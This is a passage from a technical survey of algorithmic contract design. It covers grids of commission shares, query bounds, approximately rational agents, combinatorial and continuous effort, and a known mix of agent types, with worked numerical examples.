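But the upper envelope gives the exact answer in little more than a million operations. Once she has the R_i, the envelope takes about n log₂ n operations and the grid takes n/ε, so the grid is faster only if 1/ε is below log₂ n. For 1,000 actions, that requires a grid step ε of more than about 0.1. The main reason to use a grid on a table of this kind is that it is easier to program.

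### Finer steps near a share of 1

An evenly spaced grid can stay within its error bound and still lose the principal's entire profit. Suppose the agent can either do nothing at no cost or produce a reward of 100 at a cost of 97. He works only for a share of at least 0.97, which leaves the principal at most 3. On a grid with a step of 0.05, he refuses to work for 0.95, and a share of 1 leaves her nothing. She loses all 3 she could have earned, even though the loss is within the bound of 5.

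She may prefer a guarantee that she will get at least, say, 90 percent of the best profit. The grid then has to become finer as the share α approaches 1, so the step should be proportional to the part she keeps, 1 − α. Raising the share by 0.01 reduces her part by about 1 percent if the share is 0.25 (from 0.75 to 0.74), but by a third if it is 0.97 (from 0.03 to 0.02).

*Combinatorial Contracts* uses the shares 1 − (1 − ε)^i for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The parts that the principal keeps form a geometric sequence, 1, 1 − ε, (1 − ε)², and so on, so this is a geometric grid. Let β again be the lowest grid share that is not below α*. If β is 0, then so is α*, and nothing is lost. Otherwise the grid share just before β is below α*, so the principal would keep more than 1 − α* there. At β she keeps 1 − ε times as much as at that earlier share, so 1 − β is greater than (1 − ε)(1 − α*). The reward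 at β is at least R(α*), and so

(1 − β)R(β) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α*)R(α*).

With ε = 0.1, the grid begins 0, 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.344, 0.410, 0.469, 0.522. In the running example, the best of these is 0.271, which earns 2.92, above the guaranteed 2.7.

A geometric grid never reaches 1, so the principal needs to know where to stop. A share bound is a number ᾱ below 1 such that she can ignore every share above it. She needs enough grid shares for the part she keeps to fall to 1 − ᾱ or lower, which happens at the first i for which (1 − ε)^i ≤ 1 − ᾱ. Taking logarithms, this i is

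ln(1/(1 − ᾱ)) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

rounded up. Because ln(1/(1 − ε)) is at least ε, the grid has at most ⌈ε⁻¹ ln(1/(1 − ᾱ))⌉ + 1 shares, including the share of 0.

Klimm, Lippke and Warode (2026), in *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids*, give a bound of

⌈2ε⁻¹ ln(1/(1 − ᾱ))⌉ + 1

queries. Their paper is about an agent who divides his effort among activities with shared capacity limits, but this result applies to any set of actions. The extra factor of 2 pays for short numbers. Exact powers get longer at every step (0.9⁷ is 0.4782969), which matters when the cost of a query depends on the number of digits.

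Klimm and colleagues therefore space the grid by ε/2 instead of ε and round each share up to a short binary fraction. Rounding lowers the part that the principal keeps by less than (ε/2)(1 − ᾱ). Before the last share on the grid, she keeps more than 1 − ᾱ, so rounding reduces her part by less than a fraction ε/2 of what she kept one step earlier. The spacing reduces it by another fraction ε/2. Her part still falls by at most a fraction ε from one grid share to the next, so the earlier proof still applies.

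An evenly spaced grid can give the same percentage guarantee if its step is ε(1 − ᾱ). That step is fine enough for the shares closest to ᾱ but much finer than necessary elsewhere. The table shows how many shares each grid needs to secure 90 percent of the best profit, using exact powers for the geometric grid.

| Share bound ᾱ | Evenly spaced grid | Geometric grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 |
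| 0.9 | 91 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 991 | 45 |

The difference is small if the principal can rule out shares above one half, and large if the best share might be close to 1.

### Finding a share bound

*Combinatorial Contracts* derives its bound on the share from the precision of the data. If all success probabilities and costs are multiples of 2^(−k), every critical value is a fraction whose denominator is at most 2^k, so any critical value below 1 is at most 1 − 2^(−k). With 32 binary digits and ε = 0.1, this bound leads to 211 queries. Recording the same costs with twice as many digits would double that number, although the contract problem would hardly change.

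Klimm and colleagues instead obtain a share bound from two responses. The principal tries some share a below 1 at which the agent produces a positive reward, and she also tries a share of 1. The trial share earns her (1 − a)R(a). At any other share α, the agent produces at most R(1), so she earns at most (1 − α)R(1). Once that falls below the profit from the trial share, larger shares aren't worth testing. Setting the two equal gives

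ᾱ = 1 − (1 − a)R(a)/R(1).

In the running example, a trial share of 1/4 gives R(a) = 4 and a share of 1 gives R(1) = 6, so ᾱ = 1 − (3/4)(4/6) = 1/2. For 10 percent accuracy, the grid needs at most ⌈20 ln 2⌉ + 1 = 15 queries. Counting the two trial responses, the total is at most 17.

A poor trial share adds only a few queries. With a = 0.4, the bound is 0.6 and the total is 22 queries. With a = 0.2, the agent does nothing, so the principal learns only that she has to try a larger share.

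She can do without a trial share. She queries a share of 1, then works her way up the grid from 0, keeping track of the highest profit P found so far. No share above the limit 1 − P/R(1) can earn more than P, so she stops at the first grid share that reaches this limit. In the running example, using exact powers of 0.9, she finds a profit of 2.92 at a share of 0.271, which puts the limit at 0.514. She stops at 0.522, after nine queries in all.

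If a query also returns the agent's cost, one query at a share of 1 is enough to limit the search in advance. At that share, the agent picks an action with the highest welfare, W. As the share α rises from 0 to 1, his maximum utility rises from 0 to W at the rate R(α), so W is the area under the graph of R(α). In the running example, the area is 4 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/2 = 4, which equals the highest welfare.

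Klimm and colleagues use this area to show that the best linear profit, P*, cannot be too small compared with W. At every share below 1, R(α) is at most P*/(1 − α), since otherwise that share would earn more than P*. They apply this limit up to a share of 1 − W/(2R(1)), where the area under P*/(1 − α) is P* ln(2R(1)/W). The remaining strip has width W/(2R(1)) and height at most R(1), so its area is at most W/2. The two areas must add up to at least W, which gives

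P* ≥ W / (2 ln(2R(1)/W)).

For the running example this is 4/(2 ln 3), or about 1.82. Any share above 1 − 1.82/6, or about 0.70, would earn less than that. The grid takes 26 queries, including the one at 1, compared with 17 from a good trial share. It is a reasonable fallback for a principal who must fix all her other queries in advance.

### How many queries are unavoidable

Klimm and colleagues also show that no method can do much better than the geometric grid in general. One result covers lists of shares that the principal fixes in advance, and the other covers searches in which each query can depend on earlier responses. They credit the AI model Claude with working out the construction for each result, and they checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

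The lower bound for fixed lists uses an agent who chooses an effort z between 0 and his capacity u. This effort produces an expected reward of z and costs him z²/2. At a share α he chooses z = α, or z = u if α is larger than u. If u is at most 1/3, the principal's profit rises until α = u and then falls, so her best share is u. Only shares between u − 2ε/3 and u + ε earn at least 1 − ε of the best profit, so two agents whose capacities differ by 5ε/3 need different shares. At this spacing, 1/(5ε) capacities (rounded down) fit between 0 and 1/3, and a list that guarantees 1 − ε of the best profit for each of them must contain at least that many shares.

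An accuracy of 1 percent requires at least 20 shares. With a share bound of 1/2, which holds for all quadratic costs, the formula for the geometric grid allows 140. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/ε, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many shares.

This result doesn't apply to a principal who chooses each share after seeing the rewards from earlier ones. If she offers these agents a share of 1, each one works at capacity, and the reward she observes equals the best share. Klimm and colleagues leave open whether adaptive queries can always beat a fixed grid when costs are quadratic.

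For more general convex costs, they show that adapting doesn't help much. They start from an agent with R(α) = 1/(1 − α), so the principal earns exactly 1 at every share between ε and ᾱ. They divide this range into narrow windows, so that the fraction of the reward she keeps at the start of each window is 1 + 2ε times the fraction she keeps at its end. In one window, they change the costs so that the agent jumps to the end-of-window reward as soon as the window begins, which lets the principal earn 1 + 2ε there. A share outside that window still earns her only 1, which is less than 1 − ε times the best profit, because (1 − ε)(1 + 2ε) is greater than 1 for ε below 1/2.

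The agent's responses outside the altered window are the same as before, so a query elsewhere gives no hint of where it is. The principal has to check nearly every window. Any deterministic search (one that doesn't choose its queries at random) therefore needs more than

ln(1/(1 − ᾱ))/(2ε) − 3

queries for some agent of this kind. With ε = 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.99, that means at least 21 queries, while the upper bound for the geometric grid is 94. For large problems the two formulas differ by a factor of about four. With ᾱ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, as in the running example, the lower bound is below 1, so it doesn't rule out a much shorter search.

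### Agents who don't choose exactly the best action

The guarantees so far assume that the agent picks an exact best response. Suppose instead that he may pick any action that gives him utility within η of the best. In the running example, the principal can calculate a safety margin from the actions' lines. A principal who cannot list the actions needs a margin that works for all of them.

Let α be the share she would offer to an exact agent, and let action i be his best response. She offers the careless agent a larger share,

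α′ = α + √η(1 − α).

This moves the share a fraction √η of the way towards 1, so she keeps (1 − √η)(1 − α). Let k be the action that the careless agent takes. Since i is the best response to α, and k is within η of the best at α′,

αR_i − c_i ≥ αR_k − c_k,

α′R_k − c_k ≥ α′R_i − c_i − η.

Adding the two lines removes the costs and leaves (α′ − α)(R_k − R_i) ≥ −η. Dividing by α′ − α, which is √η(1 − α), gives

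R_k ≥ R_i − √η/(1 − α).

The principal's profit is (1 − √η)(1 − α)R_k, which is therefore at least

(1 − √η)((1 − α)R_i − √η).

If rewards are at most 1, the profit (1 − α)R_i from an exact agent is also at most 1. Multiplying out then shows that the principal loses at most 2√η − η, which is less than 2√η. One √η in this bound comes from the extra pay, and the other from the lower reward that the agent may still produce. A smaller increase in the share would reduce the extra pay but allow a larger drop in reward, and an increase of √η balances the two losses.

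Even small errors require a large margin. An η of 0.0001, or 0.01 percent of the highest reward, can cost the principal up to 2 percent of that reward. To keep the loss below 1 percent, η can be no more than 0.000025.

In the running example, suppose the agent's tolerance is 0.1. The highest reward is 7, so η is 0.1/7 and √η is about 0.12. The rule raises a share of 1/4 to about 0.34. The agent takes action 2 and the principal earns 2.64. If she knew the agent's options, she could offer just over 0.275 and earn almost 2.9. She pays more under the general rule because it has to allow for actions she can't see.

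In some cases nothing better is possible. Suppose the agent can produce any expected reward from 0 to 1 at no cost. An exact agent who breaks ties in the principal's favour would produce 1 without any pay. At a share α, a careless agent can let the expected reward slip to 1 − η/α before he gives up more than η. The principal then keeps

(1 − α)(1 − η/α).

This is highest at α = √η, where it equals 1 − 2√η + η. For η = 0.01, she should offer 10 percent, and she earns 0.81 instead of 1.

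*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* proves the same bound of 2√η − η for contracts of any form by moving each payment a fraction √η of the way towards the reward. It also shows that the bound is nearly exact, using a version of the last example with finitely many actions. Dütting and colleagues had used the same shift in *The Complexity of Contracts* to convert a contract that relies on a tolerant agent into one that does not.

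*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* also gives an algorithm that finds the best contract of any kind for a careless agent. It runs in polynomial time but solves about n³ linear programs and needs the full table of probabilities. Computing the margin for a linear contract requires only η and the highest reward. The margin also works for a mixture of types, because the increase depends on α, not on the agent.

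### When the calculation is imprecise

Even if the agent chooses his best effort level exactly, the principal may predict it only approximately. For example, if effort is continuous, a computer may find only a nearly best level. Klimm and colleagues handle this by computing the agent's response at one share and then offering him a slightly larger share.

Suppose the procedure finds an action at share β that is within η of the best, and that this action has an expected reward of R̃. If the principal then offers a share α′ above β, the addition from the careless-agent proof shows that the agent's true response brings in at least R̃ − η/(α′ − β). She is therefore sure to earn at least

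(1 − α′)(R̃ − η/(α′ − β)).

She can compute this amount without ever finding an exact response, and it holds however the agent breaks ties.

In the running example, let β = 0.51 and α′ = 0.52. At a share of 0.51, action 3 gives the agent 1.06 and action 2 gives him 1.04. A procedure with an error of at most 0.005 must return action 3, so the principal is sure of 0.48 × (6 − 0.5) = 2.64, and she will earn 2.88. If the error could be as large as 0.03, the procedure might return action 2, and she could then be sure of only 0.48 × (4 − 3) = 0.48, although the contract would still earn her 2.88.

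To search a whole grid this way, Klimm and colleagues set h = ε(1 − α)/8 for each grid share α. They compute a response at α + h and the profit guaranteed at α + 2h, then choose the share with the highest guaranteed profit. The permitted error in each response is proportional to ε², so making the profit ten times as accurate requires responses a hundred times as precise.

### Choosing the grid and the step

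1. If the principal can list the actions with their costs and expected rewards, she should build the upper envelope and skip the grid.
2. Otherwise she queries a share of 1. If R(1) is zero, no share will earn her anything. If it is positive, it is an upper limit on the expected reward at every share.
3. If she can accept losing a fixed amount L, she uses an evenly spaced grid with a step of L/R(1). If she wants a fraction 1 − ε of the best profit, she uses the shares 1 − (1 − ε)^i, starting from 0, and stops at the first one that is at least 1 − P/R(1), where P is the highest profit so far.
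4. If the agent may be careless by up to η, as a fraction of the highest reward, she raises the chosen share α by √η(1 − α). The margin alone can cost her up to 2√η of that reward, so a grid step much smaller than this gains her little.
5. If her response procedure is imprecise, she queries slightly below each share she might offer, and compares the profits she can be sure of.
6. If she has queries to spare, she computes (1 − α)R(β) for each pair of neighbouring grid shares α and β, and tries new shares only in the gaps where this is well above P.

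## When the agent has very many or continuous actions

A grid limits the number of best-response queries, but even one query may be hard to answer when the agent can carry out any subset of k tasks, as in *Combinatorial Contracts*.

The project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the best contract of any kind is linear. If the agent does the tasks in a set S, the project succeeds with probability f(S), which is also the expected reward. Extra tasks never lower f. Task i costs the agent c_i, and c(S) is the total cost of the tasks in S.

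Each subset counts as one action, so the upper envelope works as before but may now have 2^k lines. For a given share, the principal has to find which of the 2^k subsets the agent would choose. She also has to decide which shares to examine, and this depends on the number of critical values. Some reward functions make one of these tasks easy and the other nearly impossible.

### Value queries and demand queries

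A full table of f would need an entry for every subset of tasks, so algorithms query only the information they need. A value query takes a set S and returns f(S). A demand query takes a price p_i for every task and returns a set S that maximises f(S) minus the total price of its tasks. The term comes from auctions, where a bidder with valuation f would buy that set of goods at those prices.

Under a share α, the agent maximises αf(S) − c(S). Dividing by α doesn't change which set is best, so he also maximises

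f(S) − (the sum over tasks in S of c_i/α).

The agent's best response is therefore the answer to a demand query at prices c_i/α, with ties broken towards the higher reward. At a share of α = 1/2, a task that costs him 0.1 has a price of 0.2. As the share rises to 1, all prices fall by the same proportion until they equal the costs.

Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. *Combinatorial Contract Design* notes that a modest number of demand queries can replace a value query, but for many kinds of reward function, no efficient method can answer a demand query using value queries, under standard complexity assumptions. An algorithm that uses demand queries assumes that somebody can solve the agent's problem.

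### Finding every critical value

Suppose the principal can find the agent's response to any share she names. A recursive method that goes back to Eisner and Severance (1976) then finds all the critical values without listing the subsets. Write S_α for the response to a share α, and treat two sets with the same reward and cost as equal. To search the shares above L and up to R:

1. If S_L = S_R, there is no critical value in this range.
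2. Otherwise, compute the share at which the lines of S_L and S_R cross, M = (c(S_R) − c(S_L)) / (f(S_R) − f(S_L)).
3. Find S_M. If S_M = S_R, then M is the only critical value in the range.
4. Otherwise, search from L to M and from M to R in the same way.

Step 3 works because of the tie-breaking rule. If no other set beats S_L and S_R at the point where their lines cross, the agent is indifferent between them and chooses S_R, which has the higher reward. If another set beats them there, it lies on the envelope between them, and each half of the range contains at least one critical value. A program that tested for S_M = S_L instead would never stop, because it would keep computing the same crossing.

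*Combinatorial Contract Design* gives an example with three tasks that add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent does none of the tasks at a share of 0 and all three at a share of 1. The search then runs as follows.

| Range searched | Crossing M | Response at M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.6/1 = 0.6 | Tasks 1 and 2 | Split at 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | Task 1 | Split at 0.4 |
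| 0 to 0.4 | 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 | Task 1 | Critical value 1/3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1/0.2 = 1/2 | Tasks 1 and 2 | Critical value 1/2 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | All three tasks | Critical value 0.8 |

The principal earns (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.2 at a share of 1/3, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at 1/2, and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 at 0.8, so her best share is 1/2.

With N critical values, the method takes at most 2N + 1 best-response queries, including the two at 0 and 1. In this example the maximum is seven, barely fewer than the eight subsets. But if 30 tasks produce only 30 critical values, the method takes at most 61 queries instead of checking about a billion subsets.

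The critical values are even simpler to find when rewards are additive, as in this example. The agent takes up task i once αf({i}) reaches c_i, whatever else he does, so the critical values are the ratios c_i/f({i}), which are 1/3, 1/2 and 0.8 here. There are at most k of them.

### Rewards that produce few critical values

Two tasks may partly duplicate each other, or each may be useless without the other. The table compares the main classes of reward function.

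| Rewards | Critical values, at most | Best response from value queries |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | k | Check each task separately |
| Gross substitutes | k(k + 1)/2 | Greedy method |
| Ultra | k(k + 1)/2 | Greedy method that continues past losses |
| Supermodular | k | Polynomial time |
| All substitutes and complements | k(k + 1)/2 | Polynomial time for several subclasses |
| Submodular | 2^k − 1 | NP-hard in general |

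Rewards satisfy **gross substitutes** if raising the price of one task never makes a buyer drop another task whose price has stayed the same. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 are campaigns aimed at many of the same customers, and task 3 is aimed at different ones. Task 1 alone brings in 0.25, task 2 alone brings in 0.5, and the two together bring in only 0.55. Task 3 always adds 0.25. The tasks cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125, respectively.

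In this example, also from *Combinatorial Contract Design*, the agent takes task 1 at a share of 0.05, replaces it with task 2 at 0.1, adds task 1 back at 0.25, and adds task 3 at 0.5. The principal's best share is 0.1, which earns her 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Task 1 enters the agent's plan twice, so there can be more critical values than tasks.

We can bound the number of critical values by ranking the tasks by cost, from 1 for the lowest to k for the highest, and adding up the ranks of the tasks the agent takes. *Combinatorial Contracts* proves that with gross substitutes, apart from coincidental ties, each critical value either adds one task or swaps one task for another. A larger share never lowers the agent's total cost, so a swap always brings in a higher-cost task. The sum of ranks therefore rises by at least 1 at each critical value. In the example it goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 6. The sum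 can't exceed 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2, so there are at most that many critical values. Very small changes to the costs remove coincidental ties without reducing the number of critical values, so the bound also holds when there are ties. Some gross-substitutes rewards have on the order of k² critical values.

The agent's response is also easy to find by starting with no tasks, repeatedly adding the task that raises his utility most, and stopping when no task raises it.

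**Ultra rewards.** This greedy method fails when tasks depend on each other for their value. *Ultra Efficient Contracts* (Feldman and Yashin, 2025) gives an example with two tasks that are worth nothing separately and 10 together. If each costs 1 and the agent keeps the whole reward, the greedy method stops at once because either task alone loses him 1, even though doing both would earn him 8.

The remedy is to keep adding the best remaining task, even at a loss, and then choose the best set formed along the way. Rewards are called ultra if this procedure finds the best set of every size for all prices. Gross-substitutes rewards are ultra, and so are some rewards with strong complementarities, such as those in the two-task example. In that example, the agent takes both tasks once his share reaches 0.2, and the principal earns 8.

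Feldman and Yashin prove that with ultra rewards the agent may add several tasks at once at a critical value, but when he swaps, he still exchanges just one task for a higher-cost one. The sum of ranks rises either way, so there are again at most k(k + 1)/2 critical values. They also find the best share in polynomial time when the agent has an extra cost, such as fatigue, that depends only on how many tasks he takes on.

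With **supermodular rewards**, each task adds more when the agent is already doing more of the others. For example, the probability of success might be 0.1 with one of three tasks done, 0.3 with two, and 1 with all three. If each task costs 0.1, the agent does nothing until his share reaches 0.3, and then does all three tasks.

With supermodular rewards, the agent never drops a task as his share rises. Suppose he took some tasks at a low share and dropped them at a higher one. At the low share, adding them to the tasks he later kept was at least worth their cost. At the higher share, he receives more of any reward they add, and they add at least as much to his new set, which includes the tasks he kept. Adding them back would leave him no worse off, and he breaks ties towards the higher reward, so he would not have dropped them. Each critical value therefore adds at least one task permanently,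 so there are at most k critical values.

**All substitutes and complements.** Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types*, unify these results with a geometric argument. Task prices form a space with one axis per task. Flat walls divide this space into regions, and within each region a buyer wants one particular set of tasks. As the principal raises the share α, the prices c_i/α move along a straight line towards the costs c_i. Each time they cross a wall, the agent switches to a different set of tasks.

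In their class, crossing a wall adds a group of tasks, removes a group, or swaps one task for another, so the ranking argument applies unchanged. The class includes all gross-substitutes, ultra and supermodular rewards, as well as others. Baldwin and colleagues conjecture that, under two mild conditions, no larger class has a polynomial limit on the number of critical values.

The principal needs two things, of which having few critical values is one, and the other is now available in some new cases. For example, suppose the agent can choose between two product designs and between two advertising campaigns. The designs are substitutes, as are the campaigns, but a good design makes advertising more valuable. More generally, any two tasks may be substitutes or complements, as long as crossing a wall affects at most two tasks.

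You can find the set a buyer wants at given prices by starting with prices so high that he wants nothing, then changing them to the given prices one at a time. After each change, he wants either the same set or one that differs from it by one or two tasks. With 30 tasks, there are 465 such sets to compare at each of 30 steps, so finding a best response takes about 14,000 value queries.

### Where exact search fails

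A budget-additive reward is the sum of the chosen tasks' contributions, up to a cap. Suppose three tasks contribute 0.15, 0.22 and 0.35, the cap is 0.5, and each task costs the agent half of what it contributes. At a share of 0.6, the agent gains 0.1 for each unit of contribution below the cap and loses 0.5 for each unit above it. His best choice is tasks 1 and 3, which together reach the cap exactly.

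With many tasks, checking whether some subset reaches the cap exactly is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. *Combinatorial Contracts* uses this to show that finding the best share is NP-hard for budget-additive rewards. In the cases it constructs, only two shares can be optimal, and the only difficulty in comparing them is computing the agent's responses.

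Budget-additive rewards are submodular, meaning that a task never adds more when the agent is already doing more of the others. Coverage rewards, which count how many customers at least one campaign reaches, are submodular too. They include the cases from the previous section with a critical value for every nonempty subset, where listing the critical values takes exponentially long even if demand queries take no time to answer. This alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since another method might not need to list most of the values.

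No such method exists for submodular rewards in general. *Combinatorial Contract Design* outlines a proof by Dütting, Feldman, Gal Tzur and Rubinstein that finding the exact best share requires exponentially many demand queries. In their construction, exponentially many shares lead to different sets but earn the principal the same profit. At any prices, only a few sets come close to being the buyer's favourite, so each query gives information about only those few. If a small change makes one set slightly more profitable than the rest, the principal needs exponentially many queries to find it. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about NP.

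Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger showed that, for submodular rewards, no polynomial-time algorithm using only value queries can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit unless P = NP.

### A nearly best share despite 2^k actions

With demand queries, the principal can get as close to the best profit as she likes by using a geometric grid. The share bound in *Combinatorial Contracts* depends on the number of digits in the data. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds that depend on the number of tasks instead. Its method works for any reward function that never falls as the agent does more.

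Let W be the highest welfare, which the principal learns from the response at a share of 1. Let α* be the best share and S* the set it induces, and let c_j be the cost of the most expensive task in S*. The welfare of S* is at most W, so f(S*) ≤ c(S*) + W. The agent doesn't lose money, so α*f(S*) ≥ c(S*). Together these give

α* ≥ c(S*)/(c(S*) + W) ≥ c_j/(c_j + W).

The principal therefore keeps at most W/(c_j + W) of the reward.

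For a limit in the other direction, recall that the best linear contract earns at least the highest welfare divided by the number of actions, which is W/2^k here. The set S* contains at most k tasks, none costing more than c_j, so f(S*) is at most kc_j + W, and hence at most k(c_j + W). It follows that

1 − α* ≥ W / (k2^k(c_j + W)).

In the example with additive rewards, W is 0.4 and the most expensive task in the best set costs 0.1. The limits place the best share between 0.2 and about 0.97, and the actual value is 0.5.

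The two limits on the share the principal keeps differ by a factor of k2^k. Although this factor is enormous, a geometric grid can cover the range in about ln(k2^k)/ε steps, and the logarithm is roughly 0.7k. The bound is therefore useful for limiting the principal's search, even though it is nearly worthless as a profit guarantee.

She doesn't know which task in S* has the highest cost, so she runs a separate grid for each task with a positive cost. She also tries a share of 0, in case free tasks alone are best. This takes O(k²/ε) demand queries and as many value queries. With 30 tasks and a target of 90 percent of the best profit, the grids contain 6,930 shares.

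That is more than the 211 queries that the older bound requires for data with 32 binary digits, but this count doesn't grow with the number of digits. Dütting and colleagues prove that if rewards are subadditive, meaning that two sets of tasks together never bring in more than the sum of what they bring in separately, the best linear contract earns at least W/k, even if there are exponentially many critical values. The number of queries then falls to O(k log k/ε), and the grids for 30 tasks contain 1,980 shares.

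All these guarantees assume that the agent solves his own problem exactly. That is doubtful when the problem is NP-hard, as with budget-additive rewards and many tasks. A principal who expects him to choose a nearly optimal set of tasks can add the safety margin for careless agents, whose size doesn't depend on the number of actions.

### Continuous effort

An agent may also decide how much time to give each activity. Klimm and colleagues let the agent choose an effort x_i for each of k activities, where each unit of effort on activity i brings an expected reward of m_i. Capacity limits cap the total effort on groups of activities. For example, a contractor may have a limit on the hours for each project and another on the total hours for all projects. The limits can also describe machines that several activities share.

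If each unit of effort on activity i costs a fixed amount c_i, the problem stays easy. The agent prioritizes the activities with the highest net return, αm_i − c_i. His plan changes only when a net return rises above zero or two activities swap ranks. With k activities, the principal therefore has to check at most k(k + 1)/2 + 1 shares, including 0.

With quadratic costs, β_i x_i²/2 for each activity, each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The agent's response now changes gradually with the share, and the breakpoints are the shares at which its rate of change shifts. Klimm and colleagues illustrate this with two activities that bring in 27 and 81 per unit of effort and have costs x_1²/2 and 3x_2². The agent can spend at most 1 unit on activity 1 and 3 units in total.

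| Share | Effort on activity 1 | Effort on activity 2 | Expected reward | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/27 | 1 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 65 |
| 4/27 | 1 | 2 | 189 | 161 |
| 11/54 | 1 | 2 | 189 | 150.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 3 | 243 | 162 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 243 | 121.5 |

At a share of 4/27 the agent has used all his capacity, so a slightly larger share only lowers the principal's profit. Above 11/54 he starts to move effort from activity 1 to activity 2, and her profit rises again. A principal who stopped at the first peak would earn 161 instead of 162.

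The agent's response to any one share is easy to compute by starting from zero effort and repeatedly raising effort on the activity where another unit is worth most to him. Effort on an activity stops rising when it reaches a capacity limit or when another unit is no longer worth the extra cost. The best share is harder to find, because the number of breakpoints can grow almost as fast as 2^k. Klimm and colleagues prove that finding the best share exactly is NP-hard. With budget-additive rewards, by contrast, the difficulty was in computing the agent's response.

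Their proof also uses subset sum. They build a set of activities whose reward, plotted against the share, stays below a straight line except at shares that correspond to sums of subsets, where it touches the line. They add a second, independent set of activities with its own line and touching points. The combined reward touches the combined line only at shares where both sets touch their own lines, and they choose the numbers so that such a share exists exactly when the subset sum problem has a solution. The principal's best profit reaches a certain threshold only if there is a solution.

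Many practical cases avoid this difficulty. If the capacity limits apply to groups that don't overlap, there are at most k breakpoints. Between consecutive breakpoints the reward is a + bα, so the profit (1 − α)(a + bα) is quadratic in the share α, and the principal can find its highest point directly. The best share may lie between breakpoints, so checking only the breakpoints isn't enough.

### Why shares above 1/p are unnecessary

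A principal who accepts a nearly best share needs very few queries if costs are homogeneous of degree p for some p above 1, meaning that multiplying every effort by t multiplies the total cost by t^p. Quadratic costs have p = 2, because doubling every effort quadruples the total cost. Klimm and colleagues show that the principal never needs to offer a share above 1/p. They assume costs are convex and the agent can choose zero effort and any mixture of two feasible plans.

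Without capacity limits, the reason is simple. Multiplying the share by some number multiplies all the agent's efforts by that number to the power 1/(p − 1). The principal's profit is then proportional to

(1 − α)α^(1/(p−1)),

which is highest at α = 1/p. With quadratic costs, for instance, effort is proportional to the share, and (1 − α)α is highest at 1/2.

Capacity limits can only slow this growth. To see why, let x be the agent's best plan at share α, and y his best plan at a larger share α′. Write r(x) for the expected reward of plan x, and X = c(x)^(1/p) for its size, which doubles when all efforts double. Let Y be the size of y.

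Suppose the agent at share α moves a small fraction s of the way from x towards another feasible plan z of size Z. His pay changes by sα(r(z) − r(x)). Because costs are convex, the size of his plan becomes at most X + s(Z − X), so for small s his cost rises by at most about spX^(p−1)(Z − X). Since x was his best plan, the move can't make him better off, and therefore

α(r(z) − r(x)) ≤ pX^(p−1)(Z − X).

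Taking z to be zero effort gives αr(x) ≥ pX^p. Taking z = y gives

α(r(y) − r(x)) ≤ pX^(p−1)(Y − X).

The same argument at the share α′, with a move from y towards x, gives

α′(r(y) − r(x)) ≥ pY^(p−1)(Y − X).

If Y is no larger than X, the reward has not grown at all. If Y is larger, the last two inequalities imply that (Y/X)^(p−1) is at most α′/α. So Y is at most gX, where g = (α′/α)^(1/(p−1)) is the growth in effort without capacity limits. Then

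r(y) − r(x) ≤ (g − 1)pX^p/α ≤ (g − 1)r(x),

and r(y) is at most g times r(x).

The reward divided by α^(1/(p−1)) therefore never rises as the share α rises. The principal's profit is this ratio times (1 − α)α^(1/(p−1)), which falls once α passes 1/p, so her profit can't rise beyond that point. In the example with two activities, the best share is 1/3, below the limit of 1/2. For a single activity with costs x^p/p and enough capacity, the best share is 1/p, so no limit below 1/p would hold in every case.

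Using 1/p as the share bound in the grid formula of Klimm and colleagues gives at most

⌈2ε⁻¹ ln(p/(p − 1))⌉ + 1

queries. The table shows the result for a guarantee of 90 percent of the best profit.

| Degree p | Largest share needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 10 |

The number of activities doesn't appear in the formula, so with quadratic costs, 15 queries are enough whether there are two activities or two thousand. Each response does take longer to compute when there are more activities. The principal can also write down the list of shares before she knows anything about the rewards, the capacity limits or the size of the costs.

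The bound weakens as p approaches 1 and disappears when costs are linear, though with linear costs she can find the exact best share. The bound also doesn't cover a mixture of linear and quadratic costs, or a fixed cost for starting an activity, because such costs don't scale by a single power. For these costs, she needs a share bound from the agent's responses, such as the one from a trial share.

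## When the agent's type is unknown

When a company sets one commission for its whole sales force, the agents differ in what effort costs them and in what it produces. An agent's type is his private list of costs and outcome probabilities. The principal may know how common each type is, have data on a sample of agents, or know nothing until she starts offering contracts.

### A known mix of types

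Suppose there are ℓ types, each with n actions, and the principal knows the probability of each type. Under a share α she earns 1 − α times the average expected reward, weighted by these probabilities. This average changes only at a critical value of some type, so the best share is again either 0 or a critical value. Each type has at most n − 1 critical values, so there are at most ℓ(n − 1) in all.

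To find the best share, the principal builds each type's upper envelope and merges all the critical values into one sorted list. She then goes through the list from left to right, updating the average reward at each step. With 1,000 types and 10 actions each, she has at most 9,001 candidates to check.

Suppose a third of the salespeople are experienced and match the running example. The rest are novices, for whom every action costs 1.5 times as much. A novice switches to action 2 at a share of 3/8 and to action 3 at 3/4.

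| Share | Reward from an experienced agent | Reward from a novice | Average reward | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 4.67 | 2.33 |
| 3/4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

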